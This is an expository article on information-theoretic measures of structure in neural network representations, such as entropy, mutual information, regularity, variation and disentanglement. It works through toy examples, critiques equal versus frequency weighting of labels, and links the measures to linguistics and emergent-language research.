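# Information-theoretic measures of structure in neural network representations

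## What it means for representations to be structured by their inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes these parameters until the function performs some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Between input and output, the network computes vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector it computes at a given stage for an input, or for one piece of an input, is a *representation*. Representations contain whatever information the network has kept about its input, but each can have thousands of numbers, and nobody can see how they are organised just by looking at them. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), provides ways to measure that organisation. Entropy describes how widely a set of outcomes spreads, and mutual information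 describes how much of that spread some known fact explains. Applied to a network's vectors, they measure how much features of the input, such as which word the network was given, organise the space in which the vectors lie.

### From tokens to vectors

A language model starts by cutting text into *tokens*, usually words or parts of words, and looking up a starting vector for each. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write out what one layer does. If h is the list of vectors entering the layer, one per token, then, leaving aside a rescaling step:

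h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention. For each position in the text, attention computes weights over positions that add up to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the vector. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a nonlinear function that the layer applies to each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Both steps add to what is already there, so a vector deep in the network is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

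The same token gets different vectors in different sentences because attention mixes in information from its context. In "they walked along the river bank" and "they robbed the bank", the token "bank" starts from the same embedding, but attention adds information from "river" in the first sentence and from "robbed" in the second. After a few dozen layers, "bank" may have as many different vectors as it has contexts. The architecture doesn't determine how far apart these vectors end up. A model could keep them all in one tight cluster, form one cluster for rivers and another for money, or scatter them among the vectors of unrelated words.

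Training gradually determines which of these arrangements a model develops. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training, and running the same text through them in order shows how the arrangement forms. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning is Forgetting* for OLMo2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion parameters. They followed it through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and based their estimates on 10,000 samples from a broad crawl of the web.

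### How far a label accounts for a vector

A model turns each sentence into a sequence of vectors, one per token. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) pool the vectors from all sentences and group them by *labels*, meaning known features of the input. In the phrase "the fine print", the vector for "fine" belongs with all other vectors for the token "fine", with the vectors for adjectives, and with those for "fine" when it follows "the". The labels are easy to obtain because whoever feeds text to a model knows which tokens went in.

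Representations are structured by a label to the extent that the label accounts for where the vectors lie. If all the vectors for "fine" sit at one point, and every other token likewise has its own point, the token accounts for everything. It accounts for nothing if the vectors for "fine" are as scattered as the full set of vectors. Trained networks fall somewhere in between, depending on the label chosen. For example, a model might group adjectives loosely while separating individual adjectives sharply.

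Behavioural tests do not answer this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can produce identical outputs in radically different ways. One may rely on features that hold up in new situations, and the other on shortcuts that do not. Behavioural tests are fast, need few resources and remain the natural first check, but they cannot distinguish such models until they include an input on which the shortcut fails.

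At the other extreme, researchers trace *circuits*, which are parts of the network's graph of computations, such as a few attention components and the connections between them, that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers verify a circuit by altering its components and checking whether the behaviour changes. This gives causal evidence but takes computing power and researchers' time, and Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain how a model produces one specific token. Conklin and colleagues want to consider learning "at the scale of an entire model", which is hard to do with circuits.

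The statistical approach does not establish causation. A label may account for much of the arrangement of the vectors even if the model never uses that relationship. By the criteria in Barez and colleagues, a claim about mechanism needs an intervention, so a measure of how vectors group by label is only a description. It can still be useful without explaining how the grouping arose.

### Entropy and the quantities built from it

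The simplest form of entropy requires a finite list of outcomes, but vectors vary continuously. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* handles continuous signals by dividing them into a large but finite number of small regions, and the same method works here. Suppose we have already sorted the vectors into finitely many *cells* (choosing the cells is hard, and the choice matters). Let X be a vector's label and Z its cell. Here is a toy case with eight vectors, two tokens and four cells.

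| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bank" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All vectors | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Entropy* is the average surprise of an outcome, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The cells in the bottom row have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. It would be 0 if all eight vectors shared a cell and log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for four cells, if they were spread evenly.

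*Efficiency* is entropy divided by that maximum, so it always lies between 0 and 1:

E(Z) = H(Z) / log₂ n, where n is the number of cells

In the toy case, efficiency is 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis that develops the approach at length, shows why a text can have higher entropy but lower efficiency than another. The word frequencies of *King Lear* have an entropy of 7.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or about 10.4 bits. A document of the same length that repeats only "king" and "lear" has an entropy of 1 bit. Yet the play has an efficiency of 0.79, while the repetitive document has an efficiency of 1 because it uses its two words equally often. High efficiency in a network therefore means only that the vectors are spread evenly over the cells, not that the representations are good.

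*Conditional entropy* is the spread that remains once the label is known:

H(Z|X) = Σ p(x) H(Z|X=x)

The vectors for "the" all fall in one cell, so their entropy is 0 bits, while those for "bank" have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Each token makes up half of the data, so the conditional entropy is 0.75 bits. In this example, those 0.75 bits come from context. The network computes each vector from the complete sentence, so the sentence determines the vector exactly, but the label "bank" leaves out the rest of the sentence.

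*Mutual information* is the difference:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

In the toy case, the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the fall in uncertainty about the label once the cell is known. Here the cell identifies which of two equally common tokens occurred, so uncertainty falls by exactly 1 bit. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the labels, so a label with many values, such as the pair of tokens, can explain more than a label with few.

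The sources average conditional entropy over labels in different ways. The formula for conditional entropy weights each label by how often it occurs, and so do Conklin and colleagues. The thesis, like Conklin and Smith, counts every label equally. The two methods agree when both tokens are equally common. But suppose the data held sixty vectors for "the", all in cell A, and the same four for "bank". The entropy of the whole set drops to about 0.43 bits, and the weighted formula gives a mutual information of about 0.34 bits. The unweighted average of the two conditional entropies is still 0.75 bits, and subtracting it from 0.43 gives −0.32. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the unweighted quantity is not, strictly, mutual information. Token frequencies in natural text are much more like sixty to four than four to four, so figures computed with the two methods should not be compared.

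*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(z) log₂ ( p(z) / q(z) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. It can be read as the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. In the table, the distribution of "bank" over the cells diverges from the distribution of all vectors by 1 bit. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because half of all vectors lie in cell A, where "bank" never occurs. Mutual information is the average divergence of each label's distribution from the distribution of all vectors, weighted by label frequency. The divergences for "the" and "bank" are 1 bit each, so the mutual information is 1 bit, as before.

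The *data processing inequality* limits what computation can do. Let Y, X and Z form a chain, so that Z depends on Y only through X. Then:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

Let X be the text so far, Y the next word and Z a representation computed from X alone. If X carries 1 bit of information about Y, Z can carry at most 1 bit about Y. Z also cannot carry more information about the next word than it does about the text so far, so I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues treat compression as optimal when these two quantities are equal.

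Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, the information that *all* the vectors together hold about the text can only stay level or fall with depth. The information at a single position can rise without violating the inequality, because attention brings in information from other positions. For example, the starting vector for "bank" holds nothing about "river" beyond what the word "bank" itself suggests, but a few layers later it may hold a good deal. Information measured from cells can also rise, because the network computes each layer from the previous layer's vectors, not from the cells into which a researcher later sorts them.

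### What a method of this kind has to deliver

Conklin argues that any framework for interpreting neural networks should explain how representations are structured, how they change during training, how design choices such as size or learning rate affect them, and which structures generalise best. A structure generalises well if it lets a model cope with inputs unlike those it trained on.

A method for measuring structure should examine representations directly instead of inferring their structure from their effects. Behavioural tests don't do this at all. Conklin also faults probes, small models trained to predict a feature from the vectors, because they show what can be predicted but not how the space is laid out. Entropy seems more suitable because it is calculated from the positions of the vectors themselves, but the calculation divides the space into cells, and different cells give different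 values. This leaves it unclear whether the result describes the network or the choice of cells.

A measure of structure should also take little enough computation to use throughout training, ideally at every step. Probing requires training a second model, as does much work on circuits, which often relies on sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break vectors down into more interpretable parts). Counting vectors in cells requires no training, but Conklin and colleagues found that earlier ways of doing it need too much memory to be practical for large language models. They use a faster estimator, but how much accuracy this estimator loses still has to be settled.

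Finally, the method should connect what it finds to existing science, because interpretability has a human audience, and people reason best about new things by comparing them with things they already understand. Conklin compares representations to natural language and uses information theory to make the comparison precise. Such a comparison can be appealing without being useful. The test is whether the quantities it suggests predict anything researchers did not already know, especially which of several models will do well on unseen inputs.

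## Four measures: information, variation, regularity and disentanglement

Conklin and Smith use four numbers to describe a set of representations. *Information* is how widely all the vectors spread over the cells, and *variation* is how widely the vectors that share a label spread. *Regularity* is how much knowing the label reduces the spread. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which vectors with different labels occupy different cells. The definitions changed between 2024 and 2026, mostly in how they average over labels, and these changes affect what the numbers mean.

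All four measures start from the same counts. P(Z) is the distribution of all the vectors over the cells, and P(Z|x) is the distribution over the cells of only the vectors with label x. The share of vectors with label x is p(x).

A small example can illustrate all the definitions. It uses four cells and the vectors for three tokens from a longer text, "the", "cat" and "ran".

| | Share of vectors | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D | Entropy |
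|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| "cat" | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "ran" | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| All vectors | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |

Each token's row shows how its vectors divide among the cells. The bottom row is the average of the other three, weighted by each token's share of all vectors. For example, half of all vectors are for "the", and half of those are in cell A, so cell A holds a quarter of the total.

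### Information and variation

Information is the entropy of the bottom row:

information = H(Z)

Information, H(Z), ranges from 0, when every vector falls in one cell, to log₂ n, when the vectors fill all n cells evenly. Here it is at its maximum, 2 bits. It requires no labels. Conklin and Smith also use it to track compression. The dataset stays the same throughout training, so a fall in H(Z) means the model is using less of its space for the same inputs. The name is a little misleading, because vectors scattered without regard to the token would also have 2 bits.

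Variation is the average entropy of the distributions for the separate labels. With each label weighted by its frequency, it is the conditional entropy:

variation = Σ p(x) H(Z|x) = H(Z|X)

In the example, variation is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.5 bits. Variation is 0 when each token stays in one cell across all contexts. It reaches its maximum, H(Z), when the vectors for each token are spread across the cells in the same proportions as the full set, so two vectors for the same token are no more likely to share a cell than two vectors picked at random.

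Conklin illustrates the measures with randomly generated clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stands for a label. Variation corresponds to the average size of the clusters. In one series of pictures, adding a tighter cluster lowers variation even though the existing clusters stay the same. Variation is an average over labels, so a change in the mix of labels alone can change it.

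Suppose that "ran" moves from cell D to cell C, where "cat" already is. The cells then hold 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 0 of the vectors, and information falls to 1.5 bits. Variation is still 0.5 bits, since "ran" still has just one cell, so it doesn't reflect the fact that "cat" and "ran" can no longer be told apart by their cell. Information does change, but the drop alone doesn't show that two tokens have merged. Information would also have fallen to 1.5 bits if "ran" had stayed in D and all of "the" had moved into cell A, which would have kept the three tokens distinct.

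### Regularity

Regularity separates these two cases. It is information minus variation, which, with labels weighted by frequency, is the mutual information between label and cell:

regularity = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = I(X;Z)

In the original arrangement, this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Moving "ran" into C lowers it to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, while moving "the" entirely into A leaves it at 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits.

Regularity is 0 when every label has the same distribution over the cells, so knowing the label doesn't help predict the cell. Its maximum is the smaller of H(Z) and the entropy of the labels, H(X). Here, half of the labels are "the", a quarter are "cat" and a quarter are "ran", so H(X) is 1.5 bits. The original arrangement already reaches the maximum.

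Regularity is the inverse of variation, as Conklin and Smith call it, only while H(Z) is constant. When "ran" moved into C, regularity fell by a third although variation did not change. H(Z) changes in a network that compresses its representations during training, so one measure cannot replace the other.

Conklin and Smith and the later work divide information, variation and regularity by the largest possible entropy of the cells, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. The regularity of 1.5 bits becomes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the 1 bit becomes 0.5. Regularity often cannot get near 1, however, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the label. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues use 100 reference points in place of cells, whose maximum entropy is about 6.64 bits, so the regularity of such a label cannot exceed about 0.15. A score of 0.12 would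 be most of what is possible for a label with two values, such as whether people preferred or rejected a response, but only a small part of what is possible in principle for tokens, which have far more values.

### Why the weighting matters

Because Conklin and Smith count every label equally, as Conklin does in the thesis, their formula for regularity is a plain average, over the set of labels S, of the fall in entropy for each label:

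equal-weight regularity = (1/|S|) Σ [H(Z) − H(Z|x)]

In the original arrangement, the fall is 1 bit for "the" and 2 bits each for "cat" and "ran", so the average is 5/3, or about 1.67 bits. Mutual information with the labels cannot exceed their entropy, which is only 1.5 bits, so this average is not a mutual information, although both works call it one.

The error has a simple form. Subtracting the true mutual information from the equal-weight version leaves

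Σ (p(x) − 1/|S|) H(Z|x)

This is positive when common labels are more spread out than rare ones, as in the example, where it is (1/2 − 1/3) × 1 ≈ 0.17 bits. It is negative when rare labels are more spread out. This happened when the sixty vectors for "the" were all in one cell and the four for "bank" were spread across three cells, where equal weighting produced a regularity below zero.

In real text the error is more likely to be positive. Common tokens occur in many contexts, so their vectors have more opportunity to spread out. A token that occurs once has one vector in one cell, so its entropy is 0 whatever the model has learned. Equal weighting counts that token as heavily as "the", so a text with many rare words will look regular partly because its words are rare. The problem is worse for pairs of tokens, because many more of them occur only once. Frequency weighting reduces this effect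 but doesn't remove it, since a sample in which *every* label occurred once would still have a variation of 0.

Equal weights make sense for a researcher who cares more about the typical word in the vocabulary than the typical vector, since a handful of very common words make up much of any text. But the formula applies equal weights to the labels while H(Z) still reflects their actual frequencies. Using equal weights for both would fix this mismatch. In the example, the average of the three token distributions is 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of about 1.92 bits. Subtracting the equal-weight variation of 0.33 leaves 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3, the entropy of three equally common labels. The result is a proper mutual information, but for an imagined text in which the three tokens are equally frequent.

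Conklin and colleagues avoid the mismatch with frequency weights, and so compute the mutual information for the text they sampled.

### Disentanglement

Disentanglement uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how little a group of distributions overlap. Give each distribution Pᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let M be their weighted average, or mixture. Then:

JSD = H(M) − Σ wᵢ H(Pᵢ)

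The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, because mixing them adds no spread, and equals the entropy of the weights when they do not overlap. It is also the weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to the mixture. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two arbitrary distributions, it is always finite, because the mixture gives some probability to every cell that any of the distributions occupies.

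The *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* page in the documentation of dit, a Python library for information theory, illustrates the measure with two urns of coloured balls. An urn is chosen at random and a ball is drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the colours in the two urns is the mutual information between the urn and the colour of the ball. If one urn has only red balls and the other only blue, the colour identifies the urn and the divergence is 1 bit. If both urns have the same mixture, the colour gives no information about the urn and the divergence is 0.

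In the 2024 version, Conklin and Smith compare each label's distribution with that of all the other labels pooled together, then average the results. In the original arrangement, no two tokens share a cell, so each comparison gives 1 and the average is also 1.

When "ran" moves into C, the token "the" still overlaps with nothing and keeps its score of 1. For "cat", the other vectors are two-thirds "the" and one-third "ran", so they are spread evenly across A, B and C and have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Mixing them half and half with "cat", the usual convention for two distributions, puts 1/6 in A, 1/6 in B and 2/3 in C, with an entropy of 1.25 bits. The divergence is 1.25 − 1/2 × 1.58 ≈ 0.46. The calculation for "ran" is identical, and the average of 1, 0.46 and 0.46 is 0.64.

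The 2025 version in Conklin handles all the labels in a single divergence. It weights each label by its frequency and divides by the entropy of the labels so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

disentanglement = [H(M) − Σ p(x) H(Z|x)] / H(X)

Before the move, this is (2 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 1, and after it, (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Conklin prefers this version because it takes one calculation instead of one per label and weights each label by how often it occurs.

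The two versions give similar scores for three tokens but differ more for a large vocabulary. If 1,024 equally common tokens share 512 cells in pairs, each token is indistinguishable from exactly one other. The cell provides 9 of the 10 bits needed to identify the token, so the 2025 version gives 0.9. The 2024 version compares each token with the 1,023 others, only one of which overlaps with it, and gives about 0.99. Comparing one label with the rest makes collisions between particular tokens hard to detect, because so little of the rest falls in any one cell. But it also gives a separate score for each label, which helps identify which tokens overlap with many others.

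### Disentanglement is a rescaled mutual information

Before the division by H(X), the 2025 disentanglement is nothing other than the mutual information between label and cell. The proof is short. Suppose that each vector has exactly one label from the set. The probability that the mixture gives to a cell z is

M(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x) = p(z)

This is the ordinary rule for finding the total probability of z from its probability under each label. The mixture is therefore the distribution of all the vectors, so H(M) = H(Z). Substituting this into the divergence gives

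H(M) − Σ p(x) H(Z|x) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = I(X;Z)

The identity requires the weights to be the true frequencies of the labels and every vector to have a label. A few vectors may have no label. For example, when the labels are pairs of a token and the one before it, the first token of a text has none. The mixture then covers only the labelled vectors, and the identity holds for those.

Conklin notes that the divergence is implicitly a mutual information, yet presents regularity and disentanglement as measures of different structures. With frequency weights throughout, they differ only in scale. Regularity is I(X;Z) / log₂ n and disentanglement is I(X;Z) / H(X), so disentanglement is always regularity multiplied by log₂ n / H(X). In the example, this factor is 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33, so regularity values of 0.75 and 0.5 correspond to disentanglement values of 1 and 0.67.

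This factor is constant for a fixed text and a fixed number of cells. The two measures therefore have curves of the same shape when plotted over training, and together they count as only one piece of evidence. In the thesis the curves can differ, but only because regularity there uses equal weights. The 2024 disentanglement has some information of its own because it averages many separate comparisons.

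The division by H(X) is still useful because it changes the question. Mutual information can also be written as H(X) − H(X|Z), so

disentanglement = 1 − H(X|Z) / H(X)

In this form, disentanglement is the share of the uncertainty about the label that is removed by knowing the cell. After "ran" moves, half of all vectors lie in C, where "cat" and "ran" are equally likely, so H(X|Z) is 0.5 bits and disentanglement is 1 − 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Variation, H(Z|X), is the uncertainty about the cell when the label is known.

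A small number of cells also limits this measure. Conklin uses 50 reference points in most of the thesis's work on large models, and 50 cells have a maximum entropy of 5.64 bits. If the labels were the words of *King Lear*, whose entropy is about 10.4 bits, disentanglement could not exceed about 0.54, even if a network gave each word its own well-separated point. A score below 1 may therefore result from too few cells rather than from overlap between the vectors.

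### Does high regularity mean a one-to-one mapping?

Conklin associates each measure with a kind of mapping from labels to representations. Variation corresponds to one-to-many mappings, in which a token has different representations in different contexts, and entanglement to many-to-one mappings, in which different tokens share a representation. Regularity corresponds to one-to-one mappings, in which each token always has the same representation and shares it with no other token. These ideas come from the study of language, and we can check by calculation whether the formulas match them. The table gives the frequency-weighted measures for five arrangements of the same three tokens.

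| Arrangement | Information | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one: "the" in A, "cat" in C, "ran" in D | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 |
| Original: "the" split between A and B | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 |
| "ran" moved into C with "cat" | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Collapsed: every vector in A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Scattered: every token spread evenly over all four cells | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

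In the collapsed arrangement, every token has a single fixed representation, so its label determines exactly where its vector lies. Conklin and Smith describe regularity as highest when the label reveals everything about the representation, but here regularity is 0 because the cell was certain even without the label. Perfect predictability is therefore not enough for high regularity. Likewise, low variation alone doesn't show that a network is orderly, since a network that maps everything to one point has a variation of 0.

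High regularity doesn't guarantee a one-to-one mapping either. In the original arrangement, "the" has two representations, so the mapping is partly one-to-many. But its regularity is 1.5 bits, the same as for the true one-to-one mapping and the most that these labels allow. Equal weighting gives the original arrangement a higher score (1.67 bits) than the one-to-one mapping (1.5 bits), even though the original arrangement is less regular.

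At the resolution of the cells, a mapping is one-to-one only when the label determines the cell, so H(Z|X) = 0, and the cell determines the label, so H(X|Z) = 0. Then I(X;Z) = H(Z) = H(X). Checking this requires two ratios, I(X;Z) / H(X) and I(X;Z) / H(Z), which statisticians call uncertainty coefficients. In the original arrangement, the first ratio is 1 and the second is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the one-to-one mapping, both are 1. In the collapsed arrangement, the first is 0 and the second is undefined because H(Z) is 0.

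The first ratio is the 2025 version of disentanglement. The second is the share of the representations' spread that a label accounts for, and it leads to the last two quantities in this family.

### Dividing the spread among nested labels

A vector can have several labels of increasing detail. In "the fine print", the vector for "print" has the token label "print", the *bigram* label "fine print" (the token with the one before it) and the *trigram* label "the fine print". Conklin and colleagues stress that a bigram label still applies to a single vector, not to a pair of vectors joined together. The vectors for "fine print" are thus a subset of those for "print", and the bigram label explains everything the token label does.

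To separate the levels, Conklin defines *information proportion*. It takes the regularity of a set of labels, subtracts the regularity of the next coarser set, and divides by the entropy of the representations:

proportion(fine) = [regularity(fine) − regularity(coarse)] / H(Z)

For tokens, the coarsest labels in this series, there is nothing to subtract. With frequency weights, the chain rule for mutual information justifies the subtraction:

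I(Z; bigram) = I(Z; token) + I(Z; previous token | token)

The last term is how much information the previous token adds about a vector's position when the current token is already known.

Suppose that in the original arrangement "the" falls in cell A after "saw" and in cell B after "in". The token explains 1.5 of the 2 bits, so the token proportion is 0.75. The bigram explains all 2 bits, so the bigram proportion is (2 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25. If the previous token didn't affect where "the" falls, the bigram proportion would be 0.

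Equal weights can break this accounting by making more detailed labels appear to explain less than coarser ones, which cannot happen with a real mutual information. If "the" follows ten different tokens and spreads evenly over A and B after each of them, while "cat" and "ran" each follow only one, the previous token explains nothing. But ten of the twelve bigrams now have an entropy of 1 bit, so the equal-weight variation rises from 0.33 to 0.83 bits. Regularity falls from 1.67 to 1.17 bits, and the bigram proportion is −0.25.

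The labels also have to be nested. Bigrams are nested in tokens because a bigram determines its token. Tokens are not quite nested in parts of speech, because a token can have more than one part of speech. For example, "fine" is an adjective in "the fine print" and a noun in "pay the fine". Subtracting the regularity for part of speech from the regularity for tokens therefore doesn't isolate what the token adds.

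A similar subtraction seems to affect some of the figures in Conklin and Smith. For one of their two datasets, they report an information of 0.957 and a bigram variation of 0.754. Their formula should then give a bigram regularity of 0.203, but the table lists 0.097. Subtracting the token regularity of 0.107 from 0.203 gives almost exactly that value, and the figures for the other dataset fit the same pattern. Their bigram regularity is therefore best read as the regularity that bigrams add beyond that of tokens.

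Whatever the most detailed labels leave unexplained is the *residual*. In words, Conklin defines it as the entropy of the representations minus the regularity of the most detailed set, as a share of that entropy:

residual = [H(Z) − regularity(finest)] / H(Z)

The formula printed in the thesis omits the subtraction, so it gives the share that the labels explain instead of the residual share. In the example where the previous token decides between A and B, it would give a residual of 1, although the true residual is 0. Conklin and colleagues include the subtraction but not the division, so their formula gives an amount of entropy instead of a share. With frequency weights, the shares for all the levels and the residual add to 1. For instance, if the previous token had no effect on "the", the shares would be 0.75 for tokens, 0 for bigrams and 0.25 for the residual.

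The residual comes from parts of the text that the labels don't cover, not from noise, because the input determines each vector exactly. Conklin and colleagues only use sequences of up to four tokens, because longer ones are too rare in their sample to measure. They suggest that the residual reflects finer distinctions in the rest of the context, which can be up to 512 tokens long.

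## What the measures take from the study of language

The measures of regularity, variation and disentanglement come from a comparison between networks and languages. A language maps meanings to forms, such as the idea of a dog to the word "dog" and, in more complicated ways, whole events to whole sentences. A network maps its inputs to vectors, and its later layers turn those vectors into an output, a little like a listener working out a meaning from words. Conklin and Smith therefore study the vectors that form during training "as a kind of language in their own right".

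Conklin chooses language as the model because languages and neural networks face similar demands. People learn a language from a limited sample of sentences and then understand sentences they have never heard, and developers want networks to generalize in the same way. The comparison also depends on where linguistic structure comes from, because there would be little reason to look for it in a network if it came from a faculty that only humans have. Conklin relies on research that explains much of this structure by general pressures, since speakers need to express many things and learners need a system simple enough to acquire. This explanation is open to dispute, because linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky give innate knowledge a larger role.

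### Words, synonyms and homonyms

Each measure has a counterpart in language.

| Mapping from meaning to form | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | "Dog" names the same animal in every context | Regularity |
| One-to-many | "Dog", "canine", "pup" and "mutt" name the same animal | Variation |
| Many-to-one | "Bank" names a riverside and a financial institution | Low disentanglement |

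Real languages mix all three, and each is useful. Synonyms such as "pup" and "canine" carry information about context. Homonyms such as "bank" keep the vocabulary small but introduce some ambiguity, which the rest of the sentence usually resolves. Too much variation makes a language hard to extend. Conklin imagines a language with a different word for a dog depending on what the dog has in its mouth. Its speakers could refer very precisely to a dog with a bone but would have no word for a dog with a smartphone.

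The correspondence reverses when the labels are words, as they usually are in work on language models, because the model then starts from the form rather than the meaning. If it gives "bank" one group of vectors near rivers and another near money, the token has high variation, but linguists would call "bank" a homonym. If it puts "couch" and "sofa" in the same cell, the tokens overlap, but linguists would call them synonyms. Conklin expects intuitions about the advantages and disadvantages of synonymy and homonymy to carry over broadly to vectors, but the reversal makes that doubtful. Overlap between "couch" and "sofa", for example, might show that the model has learned what they mean.

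### Regularity in human learners

Learners *regularise* a language when they make it more predictable than the version they heard. Conklin cites two papers for ways to measure this: Smith and Wonnacott (2010) and Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith's *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2019). Kenny Smith, Conklin's co-author, co-wrote both. An invented language with two plural endings shows how entropy can measure regularisation.

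| Use of the endings | Entropy of the ending | Entropy once the noun is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every noun takes "-ka" or "-po" at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half of the nouns always take "-ka", the rest always "-po" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Every noun takes "-ka" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Learners who start with two endings used at random can remove all the unpredictable variation either by keeping only one ending or by using each ending in predictable contexts. Linguists call both changes regularisation. Regularity defined as mutual information rises only in the second case, where both endings survive, so the term has a narrower meaning in the network measure than in linguistics.

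This research also suggests that smaller networks should regularise more. Many researchers think that people with less available memory regularise more, because they have trouble retaining rare forms. A person's memory is difficult to vary in an experiment, but a researcher can set the size of a network.

### Languages invented by networks

The measures come more directly from research on *emergent languages*, in which networks develop a code to communicate. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys about ten years of this work. In one common setup, the reconstruction game, a sender network receives a meaning and produces a string of symbols. A receiver network gets only the string and must reproduce the meaning. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training adjusts both networks to make the receiver succeed more often.

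In such experiments, the networks could communicate about thousands of meanings that were not in their training data, yet their languages scored poorly on tests of *compositionality*, the property that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argued from two experiments that non-compositional languages can generalise as well as compositional ones, or better, depending on the task. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) calls some such conclusions too strong and reports that compositionality seems essential when the evaluation uses a proper dataset.

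Conklin and Smith offered another explanation in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2022), which Conklin reprints in the thesis. They argue that the invented languages are compositional, but vary in ways that hide this from the usual tests. One such test, *topographic similarity*, measures how strongly the difference between two meanings correlates with the number of edits needed to turn one's signal into the other's. Synonyms and free word order lower it because they give similar meanings dissimilar signals. Another, *residual entropy*, is low when each piece of a signal identifies a single element of meaning, so homonyms raise it. Natural languages are compositional even though they are full of synonyms and homonyms and many allow fairly free word order.

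In their game, each meaning had a subject, a verb and an object, as in "Ollie loves Osgood". With 25 options for each role, there were 25³ = 15,625 meanings. The sender could use up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. Three characters would have been enough to give each meaning its own string, since 26³ = 17,576. Six allow about 309 million strings, or nearly 20,000 per meaning, so the networks had plenty of room for synonyms.

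Conklin and Smith counted how often each character appeared in each position for each element of meaning, and derived four measures from these counts. All run from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a maximally variable one.

- *Synonymy* is the entropy of the characters that stand for an element such as "Ollie", taken in the position where it is lowest and divided by log₂ 26. If "A" and "B" stand for Ollie equally often, it is 1 / 4.70 ≈ 0.21.
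- *Homonymy* is the same calculation in reverse, using the entropy of the elements that a character can stand for.
- *Word-order freedom* is high when no position consistently encodes a given role. Basque, for example, allows several orders for "Ollie saw Ernest".
- *Entanglement* is high when the same positions encode several roles, much as "went" expresses both an action and a tense.

They trained networks of three sizes, with 20 runs each, and tested them on meanings held back from training. In the ordinary test, these meanings were chosen at random. In the hard test, they were selected so that their combinations of elements differed as much as possible from those in training.

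| | Ordinary test | Hard test | Average variation | Topographic similarity | Residual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular language | | | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Small networks (hidden size 250) | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Medium networks (500) | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Large networks (800) | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Random language | | | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

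The figures come from the point in training where each run did best on the hard test, which somewhat inflates the accuracy. The residual entropies come from only six runs per size. Synonymy was 0.46 for the small networks, equivalent to four or five equally common characters for each element, and 0.63 for the large networks, equivalent to nearly eight. All four kinds of variation increased with network size (correlations between 0.67 and 0.69), as expected from research on human memory. Topographic similarity fell with size (correlation −0.63), which supports the claim that it tracks regularity.

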